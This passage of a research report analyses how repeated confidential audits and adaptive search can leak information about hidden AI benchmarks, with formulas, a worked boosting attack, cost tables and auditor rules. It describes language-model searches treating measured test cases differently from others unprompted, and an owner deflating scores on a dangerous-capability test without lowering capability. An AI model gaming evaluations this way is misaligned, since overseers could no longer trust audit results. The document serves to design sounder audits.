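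These results do not show that aggregate scores alone leak enough information to cause such failures. After every round, the models received their program's speed and correctness for each setting separately, and the settings themselves were not hidden. This is closer to overfitting training data than to probing a hidden test set. The held-out settings also differed from the measured ones by design, sometimes in the arithmetic itself, so some of the lost speed may come from that difference, much like the drop on harder ImageNet images.

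The 30% rate is also uncertain, because Gallego used one type of chip and ran each model once per task. When Gallego repeated three of the runs, one program that had transferred well did so again, another failed again but for a different reason, and the third run did not reproduce its original speed-up.

### Inflation from one-bit answers

Gallego's mathematical results cover the narrower case that the experiment leaves open, in which the search learns only whether one program scores higher than another. Suppose the test set contains N randomly drawn cases and a search receives k bits of feedback in total. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, no measured score exceeds the true one by more than

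B × √( ((k + 1)·ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ),

where B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible score. The proof counts the possible histories of feedback, as Blum and Hardt's proof for the Ladder does.

Gallego also gives an attack that reaches this rate of √(k/N), apart from a constant factor. It assumes that a program can sort test cases into m equally common groups, for example by a number that appears in each input, and can perform better or worse on any group it chooses. The attack works as follows:

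1. Divide the groups into pairs.
2. For each pair, submit a program that scores σ above a reference program on one group and σ below it on the other, and ask whether it beats the reference overall.
3. A yes means that the first group has at least as many cases in the test set as the second, and a no means that it has fewer.
4. Combine the answers into a final program that does well on the larger group of every pair and badly on the smaller one.

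On fresh cases, both groups of a pair are equally common, so the gains and losses cancel and the final program is no better than the reference. On the test set, its score is higher by at least (σ/8)·√(m/N) on average. This takes only m/2 one-bit answers. With 48 test cases and 12 groups, six answers are enough to inflate the score by 14 points out of 100 in Gallego's simulation, if σ is 50 points. (The proof itself guarantees only 3 points.)

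The attacker never sees the test cases, because the submitted program sorts them when it runs. But the attack compares every program with the same reference, while an ordinary search compares each new program with the current best. Gallego's experiment is also outside the theorem, which requires at least four test cases per group.

Another theorem covers programs that can only recognise particular settings by name. If a program names at most L settings and no setting has a probability above μ, the average inflation is at most 2σL·√(μ/N). For example, a program can easily list the few numbers that cryptographic standards use, but not 100,000 possible input sizes. The bound doesn't apply to programs that sort cases into broad ranges, such as small and large inputs. Gallego checked the proofs in Lean, except for two classical inequalities they rely on.

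### What automated search changes

The reassuring evidence from Kaggle comes from competitions in which people could submit only a few times a day. At five submissions a day, an entrant needs 200 days to make 1,000 submissions. An automated search that tests a variant every five minutes can test 1,000 in about three and a half days, and it can use all the earlier scores to choose each new variant.

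Gallego's upper bound shows how much the number of submissions matters. For a test set of 10,000 items, the minimum that Roelofs and colleagues suggest, it gives these limits on inflation in percentage points, with 95% confidence:

| Adaptive submissions | One bit of feedback each | Exact accuracy each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 68 |

These are upper bounds for any strategy, and ordinary development stays far below them. Even a deliberate boosting attack with 1,000 exact scores on binary labels would gain only about 12 points. But if nobody knows how a search chooses its variants, the upper bounds are the only guarantee. A suggested minimum of 10,000 test items, based on human entrants, may be too low for a search that makes thousands of submissions.

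As with the Ladder, less information leaks if a search receives feedback only when it sets a new record. If 10,000 rounds produce at most 50 improvements, the possible histories take about 460 bits to describe instead of 10,000, and the ceiling falls from 59 points to 13. Thirteen points is still much larger than the differences between leading models on most benchmarks.

Automation does not always inflate scores. The neural network designs in Mania and colleagues' automated search were even more alike than models developed by people, and the AI agents in Bertran, Roth and Wu's experiment showed little overfitting after 50 submissions each. But that search varied designs within a fixed framework, and those agents had strict limits. A language model that can write any program has many more options, and Gallego's runs show that it may use them to treat the measured cases differently from all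 others, even when nobody asks it to.

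## What repeated confidential audits tell the model owner

An automated search like the one Gallego tested needs a score for every variant, and a confidential audit could supply those scores without showing the developer any test items. In such an audit, the model answers the test questions in a place where neither side can look, and only an agreed result comes out. Without this arrangement, either the company would have to give the auditor its model, which is its most valuable asset, or the auditor would have to send the questions through the company's ordinary interface, revealing them to the company, which might train on them.

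### Two working systems

TRUCE is an open-source platform for testing language models on private benchmarks, built at Microsoft Research India and described by Rajore, Chandran and colleagues in *TRUCE* (2024). One of its modes uses a secure enclave, hardware that runs agreed code on encrypted data and lets outsiders verify which code ran. The model owner and the benchmark owner each encrypt their material for the enclave, which decrypts it inside protected memory, runs the test and releases the result. Both owners have to trust the hardware maker, but the benchmark owner doesn't learn the model's weights or architecture, and the model owner never sees the questions.

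Another mode replaces the hardware with secure two-party computation. The two owners' computers run the calculation together by exchanging messages that look random, so neither computer ever holds the other's data in readable form. This mode hides the weights and the questions, but both sides must know the model's architecture. The efficient version TRUCE uses also assumes that both sides follow the protocol. In either mode, both owners must agree to an evaluation before it starts, and TRUCE posts the result on a public leaderboard, where the model owner can read it.

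Trask, Messing and colleagues, in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), reported what they believe to be the first such test of one organisation's proprietary frontier-class model on another's closed benchmark. They ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and they covered hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. (A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used GPT-2, a small, old model, and five rows of test data.)

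The procedure has four main steps:

1. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and compares this with the software it expects.
2. The model owner uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and the evaluation code.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, as long as the hidden parts only call functions from an approved list that cannot send data out.
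4. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both sides, as they have agreed.

In the pilot, the nonprofit evaluator AVERI decrypted the model's responses, and its staff graded them. Trask and colleagues publish no score.

This kind of enclave protects both sides unless the cloud provider and a hardware maker work together to break it. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave's signature, so AVERI depended on Google more than the general design requires. Outsiders could not rebuild all the system software to check it. AVERI also knowingly accepted proprietary Google functions in the model's code that it could not fully inspect.

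### Secure computation does not protect the result

Cryptographers call a joint computation secure if the participants learn nothing beyond the agreed output and what they can deduce from it. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou point out in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022) that this definition doesn't limit how much the output reveals. If two people securely compute their average salary, each can work out the other's salary exactly.

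Baccarini and colleagues measured this leak for larger groups. With at least five other honest participants, a single average removes less than 5% of an attacker's uncertainty about one person's salary. A second average over an overlapping group reveals more, and the increase is smallest when half of the group is new. A model owner in a repeated audit is in a stronger position than this attacker, because the hidden data stay the same while the owner chooses a new model each time.

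Cryptographers also prove that secure protocols remain secure when run many times. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (2023) explains that this property, called composability, only rules out leaks beyond the outputs and does not stop the outputs themselves from revealing private data. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (2020) assumes a perfectly secure protocol for training a model on several parties' data, and shows that one party can still learn about the others' data by querying the finished model. Every audit in a series could therefore be perfectly secure while the series as a whole leaks information about the test.

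In *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018), Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell propose using secure computation to hide a test from the seller of a model. Their motivating case is Volkswagen, which designed diesel engines to behave differently during emissions tests. They warn that a seller, or several sellers together, can still learn about the test by collecting pairs of models and scores. They suggest a noisy pass-or-fail rule as protection, but do not try out an attack.

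Neither TRUCE nor the double-blind pilot includes an analysis of what repeated results reveal. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes another enclave system, which publishes one aggregate result per audit in a public log. The system's six security goals include keeping the weights and the test data confidential, but none limits what a series of results may reveal.

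Some proposals would make repeated audits routine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding tamper-proof security processors to AI chips. These could run confidential evaluations at regular intervals during training and block further training if a model exceeded a capability threshold. The developer would get a result for each successive version of the model.

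Audits can leak information about the test set to the model owner only if the owner learns the results. If only the evaluator receives them, as the double-blind design allows, the owner learns nothing until someone reports or publishes a score.

None of these papers reports an attack on a confidential audit, so we have to infer what an owner could gain from repeated audits using results on competitions and known test sets. In the closest published cases, the attacker knows the test inputs. The developers in Hamman and colleagues' fairness attack can see everyone in the test set, and Feldman and colleagues had the ImageNet images when they raised a model's measured accuracy by 3 points.

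### Submitting a model instead of a list of answers

Unlike a competition entrant, the owner in a confidential audit submits a program and can't change its answer to item 17 alone. Acharya and Suresh note an exception when the auditor always presents the items in the same order and the program can tell an item's position. The program can then treat the seventeenth item differently from the rest, which gives the owner the same control as a competition entrant.

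The boosting attack still works when the test inputs have no fixed order, because a hash function can replace the coin tosses. The program hashes the text of each input to a number, which determines which of two variants answers. Each mixture uses a different hash function, and the owner keeps the mixtures that score above average, as in Hardt's version of the attack.

The final model contains all the rules the owner kept. For each input, it computes which variant each rule selects and uses the majority choice. As in a competition, the majority tends toward the right answer only on the hidden test items, because only those items influenced which rules the owner kept.

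Acharya and Suresh prove that their attacks also work on unseen inputs, with the same guarantees up to constant factors, as long as all the test inputs are different, since identical inputs would always get the same coin toss. The owner can therefore obtain a program that scores unusually well on the hidden items, even though the owner cannot identify any of them.

Label recovery is different because the owner must have a question before it can recover the answer. Feldman and colleagues' recovery attack varies the answers on a chosen part of the test and keeps all other answers fixed, so the rest of the test adds the same amount to every score. A submitted model can do this only if it can identify the chosen items when it receives them.

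An owner could try to get around this by collecting candidate questions, for example from old exams that the auditor might have used. Suppose the owner has 10,000 questions, including all 1,000 test items, and already knows the answers. The owner still has to find out which questions are in the test. There are about 2⁴⁶⁸⁴ possible selections, and an exact accuracy score carries at most 9.97 bits, so identifying the correct selection takes at least 470 audits. By comparison, recovering 1,000 binary labels in a competition takes at least 101 scores.

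An owner would need far fewer audits to find out whether a pool is worth pursuing. If a variant answered every question in the pool incorrectly, the drop in its score would show how many test items in the pool the model normally gets right. An owner should have no such pool for the AILuminate reserve prompts, because the writers worked under non-disclosure agreements and no model had processed the prompts.

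### An example with 100 disputed items

Suppose two model variants, A and B, each score 80% on a hidden test of 1,000 items. Both are right on 750 items and both are wrong on 150. Of the remaining 100, only A is right on 50 and only B is right on the other 50. The owner doesn't know which 100 items the variants differ on.

Only the 100 disputed items matter for a mixture of A and B. Feldman and colleagues recommend this simplification in general, counting only the items that remain hard to classify toward the size of the test. A random mixture gets 50 of the disputed items right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. After about 100 audits, the owner can keep the 50 mixtures that scored above average, which get about 54 of the disputed items right.

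On a given disputed item, about 27 of the 50 votes are then for the variant that is right, with a standard deviation of 3.5. This is 0.56 standard deviations above an even split, so the majority is right with a probability of about 71%. The final model gets 750 + 71 = 821 items right. **Its measured accuracy has risen by 2.1 percentage points, while its accuracy on fresh items is still 80%.**

The rise would look convincing in a paired comparison that did not account for the earlier audits. The final model and A differ in correctness on about 50 items, and the final model is right on about 36 of them, which would put the rise nearly three standard errors above zero.

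Part of the rise would occur even without a vote. The best of 100 random mixtures would score about 81.3% by luck, so an owner who picked the highest-scoring one would gain 1.3 points. An owner who weighted each vote by its mixture's score could resolve about 84% of the disputes correctly and gain 3.4 points.

The gain also depends on how often the two variants disagree, and it can never exceed half the share of items they disagree on, which is 5 points here. If A and B disagreed on only 20 items, the owner would resolve about 90% of them correctly but gain only 0.8 points. A disagreement rate of 10% is plausible for separately developed models, since the ImageNet models that Mania and colleagues compared differed in correctness on 15% of images. Two versions of the same model would usually differ less.

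Some owners might prefer a low score, for example on a test of dangerous capabilities like those Petrie and colleagues consider. Such an owner could keep the mixtures that score below average and lower the measured score by the same 2.1 points without making the model less capable.

### Random decoding, graded answers and rounding

The example assumes that a model always gives the same answers, that the auditor marks them consistently and that the owner sees exact scores. Real audits may fail all three conditions. The table shows what 100 audits would yield if one condition changed at a time:

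| Condition | Disputed items resolved correctly | Rise in measured score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and repeatable scores | 71% | 2.1 |
| Random decoding shifts each score by about 1 point | 60% | 1.0 |
| The grader reverses 5% of marks at random | 62% | 1.1 |
| Scores rounded to whole percentage points | 73% | 2.3 |
| Scores rounded to the nearest 5 points | 50% | 0 |

These figures come from the same normal approximation as the example and not from any actual audit.

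Language models often choose each word partly at random (random decoding), so the same model can get different scores on the same test. If this noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point, it is twice as large as the differences between the mixtures, and the owner keeps many mixtures that scored well only by luck. More audits can make up for this, and about 500 would restore the original gain.

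Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed version of Llama 3.1 on three machine configurations, using 500 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. It scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, differences they attribute to random decoding. That corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points on 1,000 items, although three runs can't give a reliable estimate. With that much noise, the attack would need about ten times as many audits. But the noise isn't guaranteed, because a model can also decode deterministically, and in the double-blind design the model owner supplies the code that runs the model.

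The attack still works when the answers are free text, because the mixtures and the vote only choose which variant answers each prompt and never combine two texts. It also works however the auditor grades the answers, as long as the final score is an average over the items.

The gain is smaller if the grades differ only slightly. Suppose the auditor grades answers from 0 to 1 and the variants differ by 0.1 on each of the 1,000 items, with each variant better on half of them. The largest possible gain is again 5 points, but 100 audits would add only about 0.7 points because each item has little influence on the score. Inconsistent grading weakens the attack just as random decoding does. Human graders, like the AVERI staff in the pilot, might mark the same response differently on different days.

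Rounding scores to whole percentage points does not protect the test set in this example. With exact scores, the owner takes a vote among the better-scoring half of the mixtures. With rounded scores, most of the 100 mixtures show 80%, and about 18 show 81% or more. By taking a vote among only those 18, the owner gets about 57 of the disputed items right, compared with 54 using exact scores, despite using fewer votes.

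Rounding to the nearest five points hides the differences between mixtures, since they all round to 80%. This protection depends on where the model's score falls. If A and B both scored 82.5%, the boundary between rounding to 80% and rounding to 85%, the rounded score would show which mixtures were above average, and the attack would work as well as before.

The same applies to an audit that reports only pass or fail. The owner learns everything needed for the vote when the pass mark equals the variants' average score, but almost nothing when it is several points away. With a pass mark of 81%, about 3% of the mixtures would pass, so an owner allowed 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of passing at least once by luck alone.

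### What 100 audits would cost

Rajore and colleagues measured how long each test item takes on computers with an Nvidia H100 chip. Multiplying their times by the number of items gives these totals:

| Model | Test items | One run, cryptography | One run, enclave | 100 runs, cryptography | 100 runs, enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, a language model | 5,153 | 17.6 hours | 4.6 minutes | 73 days | 7.7 hours |
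| BERT, a small language model | 1,821 | 40 minutes | 3 seconds | 2.8 days | 5 minutes |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 10,000 | 55 minutes | 6 seconds | 3.8 days | 10 minutes |

The totals are extrapolated from per-item times averaged over about ten samples, and they exclude the setup time for each run. The enclave adds only about 1% to Llama2-7B's ordinary running time. With cryptography, the two computers also have to exchange about 199 terabytes of data in a single Llama2-7B run.

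At these speeds, an audit of Llama2-7B on the 1,000-item test in the example would take 3.4 hours with cryptography, and the 100 audits would take two weeks. In an enclave, one audit would take less than a minute and all 100 would take an hour and a half. A mixture would probably take about twice as long with cryptography, since the protocol would have to run both variants on every item to hide which one produced the answer. The benchmark owner might also notice the mixing, because TRUCE's two-party mode reveals the model's architecture.

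Older enclave hardware can be almost as slow as cryptography. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips and processes 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At 100 tokens per item, a 1,000-item audit would take 15 hours and cost about $5.80. Running 100 such audits in a row would take 63 days.

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had become bigger obstacles than computing power. In their design, both sides must approve the code before it runs, so an owner would find it hard to get 100 variants through the process today. But their long-term goal is a standard procedure with almost no human involvement, which would also remove this limit on repeated audits.

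## Rules for auditing the same developer repeatedly

If confidential audits become cheap and automatic, auditors will need explicit rules for retesting. Available rules either reduce what the developer learns from each audit or limit how long the same test items stay in use.

### A budget for 1,000 items

Suppose an auditor has already released b bits of feedback on a hidden test set. The owner's next model can then be any of at most 2^b models, one for each possible series of results. By the counting argument behind the Ladder, the next measured accuracy is, with 95% confidence, within

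√( (b·ln 2 + ln(2/0.05)) / (2n) )

of the true one, where n is the number of test items. For 1,000 items, the formula gives these margins for an eleventh audit:

| What the owner learned from each of the first ten audits | Bits released | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or the owner fixed the model in advance | 0 | 4.3 |
| Pass or fail | 10 | 7.3 |
| One of five grades | 23 | 9.9 |
| The best score so far, in whole points | 45 | 13.3 |
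| The score in whole points | 67 | 15.8 |
| The exact score | 100 | 19.1 |

One exact score uses about as much of the bit budget as ten verdicts. An auditor who wants a margin of at most 10 points can release 23 bits before the decisive audit, which is enough for 23 verdicts, ten grades or two exact scores. For a margin of 5 points, the auditor can release only one verdict.

These margins are worst-case bounds. In the earlier example of an owner who mixes two variants, 100 exact scores raise the measured accuracy by 2.1 points, while the formula allows for 59. But an auditor who doesn't know how the owner chooses each variant can guarantee only that the increase is at most 59 points.

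The budget must also count everything else the owner learns about the results, such as separate scores for each category. If a regulator withholds a result but then blocks the model's release, the owner has in effect learned that the model failed.

### What each rule blocks and costs

| Rule | What it blocks | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold results from the owner | Any adaptation to the results | The owner can't fix failures | Nobody passes the results on |
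| Give only pass or fail | Most of the information in each score | The owner doesn't know how close the model came | The pass mark isn't near the variants' usual score |
| Give coarse scores | Comparisons between similar variants | Small real improvements disappear | Scores aren't near a rounding boundary |
| Publish only improvements | Feedback on all other variants | A small gain looks the same as a loss | Each owner has only one series of audits |
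| Add calibrated noise | Detection of any single item's effect | Similar models can swap places | The auditor keeps a running total of the privacy loss |
| Limit submissions | Attacks that need many scores | Updated models wait for a test | The auditor knows who is behind each submission |
| Use fresh items | Use of anything learned about the old items | Someone has to write and check new items | The new items are as hard as the old ones |
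| Keep a final set without feedback | Inflation of the final result | Fewer items remain for other tests | The auditor uses the set only once |

Pass/fail verdicts leak less if the series ends at the first pass. Until then, the owner has seen only fails, so they could have written down the whole sequence of models in advance. A margin of 5.5 points then covers all eleven audits at once. After a pass, the auditor would need new items for the owner's next model.

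Adding noise to scores causes problems when a verdict has legal consequences. If an auditor adds enough noise to release ten scores at the common privacy standard of ε = 1, a model one point above the pass mark fails 18% of the time. The model's owner would have good reason to demand a retest, but a retest uses more of the privacy budget.

Reserving a final set works well even when items are scarce. Suppose the auditor uses 500 of the 1,000 items for feedback and saves the other 500 for one final test. The final margin is 6.1 points, however much the owner has learned about the first 500. Reusing all 1,000 items gives a smaller margin only if the auditor has released at most five verdicts and no exact scores before the final test.

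Using new items for each audit leaves fewer items per audit, which widens the margin. An auditor with 10,000 items could use a new set of 1,000 for each of ten audits and have a margin of 4.3 points every time. If the auditor instead used all 10,000 in every audit, the margin after ten earlier audits would be 6.9 points with exact scores but 2.3 with verdicts. Replacing the items therefore gives the smaller margin only if the auditor reveals exact scores.

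New items also make it harder to see whether a model has improved. Suppose two versions each score about 80%, and on 10% of items one is right and the other is wrong. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.0 points if both are tested on the same 1,000 items, and 1.8 points if they are tested on different sets of 1,000.

MLCommons (2026) writes that continually replacing the prompts in its safety benchmark, AILuminate, requires a reserve of prompts, a way to detect when an old prompt no longer separates good models from bad ones, and enough contributors to write new ones. MLCommons also plans to recalculate, after each replacement, how well the whole set covers the 12 hazard categories and the range of difficulty. Few benchmarks have such a system. BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmark quality, gave 26 benchmarks a median longevity score of 5 out of 100. AILuminate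 scored 75, but MLCommons still expects it to degrade without maintenance.

### Who counts as one submitter

Suppose a company, its subsidiary and a business partner each receive ten pass/fail verdicts on the same 1,000 items. If the auditor counts the three organizations separately, each appears to have a margin of 7.3 points. If they share their verdicts, they have 30 bits in total, and the margin is 11.1 points.

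An auditor should treat organisations as one submitter if they can share results and use them to choose the next model. This includes parent companies and subsidiaries, and partners who fine-tune or resell the same model. Renaming a model shouldn't reset the count of past audits, and a company that buys another developer should inherit that developer's count.

The US standards agency NIST checks the identity of developers who enter its continuous test of face recognition software. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explain that developers must sign a participation agreement, write from an organisational email address and have a "non-trivial web presence". NIST may also reject software if the provider's name doesn't represent the organisation that submitted it. These checks make it hard to enter under an invented name, but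 a subsidiary with its own website would probably pass. To catch this, an auditor could require developers to disclose their corporate links and anyone with whom they share results.

Published scores complicate the count further. If a rival's model is open for anyone to download, a developer can run it on any prompt and learn as much about the hidden test from the model's published score as from a score for one of its own variants. The leak is probably small when the rival had its own reasons for building the model. But a developer could also release variants openly through a partner and read their scores on the leaderboard.

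### Tying the result to the deployed model

An audit says little about a product if the owner can test one model and sell another. A cryptographic commitment can link the two. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint:

1. Before the test, the owner combines the model's files with a secret random number, computes the fingerprint and gives it to the auditor.
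2. The owner loads the files and the random number into a secure enclave, which recomputes the fingerprint and runs the test only if it matches.
3. The enclave signs the result together with the fingerprint.
4. After release, the secure hardware that serves the model to customers signs a statement of which fingerprint it has loaded, and anyone can compare this with the audit.

The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, and the owner can't feasibly construct a different model with the same fingerprint. However, step 4 fails if the owner serves the model on ordinary hardware. The auditor can then use the fingerprint to prove which model was tested, but can't use it to prove that customers are getting the same model.

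An inspector could instead compare outputs by sending the same prompts to the audited model and the public service, provided that neither uses random sampling. Matching answers would be good evidence, but not proof, that the two models are the same, since they might differ on other prompts. NIST does a similar check before its face recognition tests, running the submitted software on validation images to confirm that the outputs are identical to the developer's.

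Google DeepMind (2026) presents the cryptographic evidence in the double-blind pilot as a way to verify that the model and the prompts both stayed private, not as a way for customers to check which model they are using.

The commitment has to cover everything that affects the answers, including filters, decoding settings and any instructions the owner adds to each prompt. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a system submitted to AILuminate may combine several models and algorithms, so a fingerprint of one model's weights could miss much of the system. AILuminate's official test also accesses the system through a hosting service or an API, a remote connection to the provider's computers, so MLCommons would have to rely on the provider's hardware for the fingerprint.

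Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, so the auditor can detect any change. But the auditor can't tell a minor correction from a retrained model, or recognise a slightly altered model under a new name. Committing to a fingerprint also wouldn't have caught Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests, because the same software ran on the road and in the test.

Commitments can make feedback safer. If an owner commits to ten variants before seeing any score, the auditor can test them all and release ten exact scores with a margin of 5.5 points for the whole batch. No variant depends on another's score, so the owner can exploit the feedback only in models built afterwards.

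### Giving developers enough information to fix failures

Withholding every result protects the test set best, but it is often bad for safety. If an audit finds that a model gives useful advice on cyberattacks, the developer needs to know this to fix it, and the fixed model then needs another audit. MLCommons notes that companies release new frontier models every few months and that each generation changes the risks. A strict limit on submissions could leave the newest version untested or delay a safety fix until the next test date.

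AILuminate separates practice from the official test. Developers can run up to 12,000 practice prompts offline as often as they like and grade the answers with an openly available program. An online practice test adds MLCommons' private grading system. The official test uses another 12,000 prompts, which MLCommons keeps secret. Developers can therefore find and correct many failures without receiving any scores on the official prompts.

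MLCommons uses the same private grading system for its online practice test and its official test. A developer could learn from the practice test which harmful answers the system wrongly accepts, then use that knowledge in the official test. Replacing the prompts wouldn't prevent this. MLCommons plans to have human reviewers look at prompts that the system handles poorly, which might catch some of these answers.

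NIST has also tried giving developers feedback once and then letting them correct their algorithms. In its *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), each developer could submit one algorithm in the first phase, between March and May. NIST sent out report cards in June and opened a second submission window in July.

An auditor could also show the owner some of the test items, then remove those items from the test. The auditor has to choose them at random before running the model. If the auditor removed the items that the model got wrong, only those it got right would remain, and the same model would score 100% next time. If the auditor showed the owner 100 of 1,000 items and the model had 80% accuracy, the owner would have about 20 failures to study. The other 900 items would still give a margin of 4.5 points, provided the auditor released no score on them.

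When a fix is urgent, the auditor could test it immediately and send the result only to the regulator. If the regulator uses that result to allow or block the release, the developer learns one bit instead of an exact score.

### Private benchmarks that limit repeated feedback

Scale AI has one of the strictest published rules. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) introduced rankings based on private prompts and announced that, by default, a model can enter a ranking only the first time its developer has any model tested on those prompts. In exceptional cases, such as a major launch, Scale AI may include a later model, but it greys out the entry and notes the risk of overfitting. A September 2025 copy of the leaderboard page repeats that the rule applies to organisations, not individual models.

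Scale AI's rule is mainly meant to protect the prompts, because a provider could keep a copy of any that reach its API. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the US college admissions test, whose human test takers can remember only a little of what they read. The rule also prevents a developer from using repeated feedback to improve its ranking by submitting variant after variant. The drawback is a constant need for new prompts, and Scale AI said it aimed to refresh the rankings several times a year.

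In NIST's face recognition test, developers may submit one algorithm every four months. Grother and colleagues say the limit is meant to slow down tuning to the test data and save computing time. NIST still lists the four-month interval on the renamed programme's page and reserves the right to change it. At that rate, 100 audits would take 33 years, whereas an enclave might run a small language model 100 times in an hour and a half. However, NIST reports separate error rates for different groups of people and types of image, so each submission reveals much more than one score.

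The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, gives no maximum number of tests per company and relies on its own judgement instead. Its *ARC Prize Verified* tells AI companies that the evaluations are "Not a Development Tool" and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. The foundation chooses which models to test and may permanently exclude a company that manipulates its results. It often tests one model at several levels of reasoning effort, which produces several scores.

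To protect the puzzles, the foundation also requires companies to agree not to retain any that reach their systems, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It calls the test set "semi-private" because it expects some leakage despite the agreements. To look for overfitting, it compares scores on public and semi-private puzzles over time. A narrowing gap may mean the hidden puzzles have leaked, but it is only a warning sign, because real improvement in the models could also raise both scores.

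The foundation's 2025 competition on Kaggle gave far more feedback. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries, or about ten each. During the contest, teams got no feedback from the private set used to pick the winners, and they had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores. But thousands of live scores were calculated on the semi-private set, which the foundation also uses to test commercial models.

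### Private benchmarks that mainly hide the items

MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts secret, but its instructions for technical users do not state a limit on official tests. The results are coarse because MLCommons sorts systems into five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", mostly by comparing their share of harmful answers with that of a reference system. A system gets the top grade only if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts (12 out of 12,000).

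Such rare failures need a different formula from the one for accuracy. If a model fixed in advance gives no harmful answers to 12,000 prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true rate of harmful answers is below 0.025%. After b bits of feedback, this limit rises to (b·ln 2 + ln 20)/12,000. Ten earlier overall grades raise it to 0.16%, so even a test with no harmful answers would no longer guarantee a rate below 0.1%. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each of the 12 hazard categories, and ten full sets of grades would raise the limit to 1.8%. These are again worst-case figures, but they show that even a few coarse grades can weaken the guarantee too much when the auditor has to certify a very low failure rate.

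MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid companies from publishing results from the practice tests, and companies may quote an official result only as MLCommons published it. This stops a company from advertising its best result from the practice tests, but it doesn't reduce what the company learns in private.

FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 338 problems across the whole benchmark, 12 of them public, and gives no limit on repeated evaluations. The private problems aren't hidden from every developer, since OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark's development, has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI explained in an earlier statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that OpenAI owned 300 problems and could see their solutions, except for 50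 that Epoch AI was setting aside. OpenAI would receive only the questions for those 50.

A developer who received exact scores on those 50 problems could check its answers one at a time by subtraction. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Epoch AI doesn't report that anyone has done it. Mathematical answers are much harder to guess than binary labels, so the scores would mainly help the developer confirm answers it already suspected.

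Hidden items can also contain errors that few people notice. When Epoch AI updated FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private but publishing what a test is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures it. Outsiders could then judge the design, although they couldn't check individual answers.

NIST launched a broader programme in 2026 for testing AI models on hidden data. *AITE Overview* describes its first three tests, which have 641 trials on quantum devices, 10,000 on human genetics and 3,000 on public safety images. NIST posts the results of all submitted systems and names the organisations behind them, so a developer can't publish only the best of many attempts. But every posted score also gives the developer feedback. In the first entry in *AITE Test Results*, an example model has an error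 of 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.30.

NIST states no limit on resubmission in the programme's overview or road map. The programme currently accepts very few outside models, which limits feedback in practice. But in the road map, NIST (2026) plans to expand to hundreds of tests and automate the process fully, so the programme may eventually need a limit like the one for face recognition.
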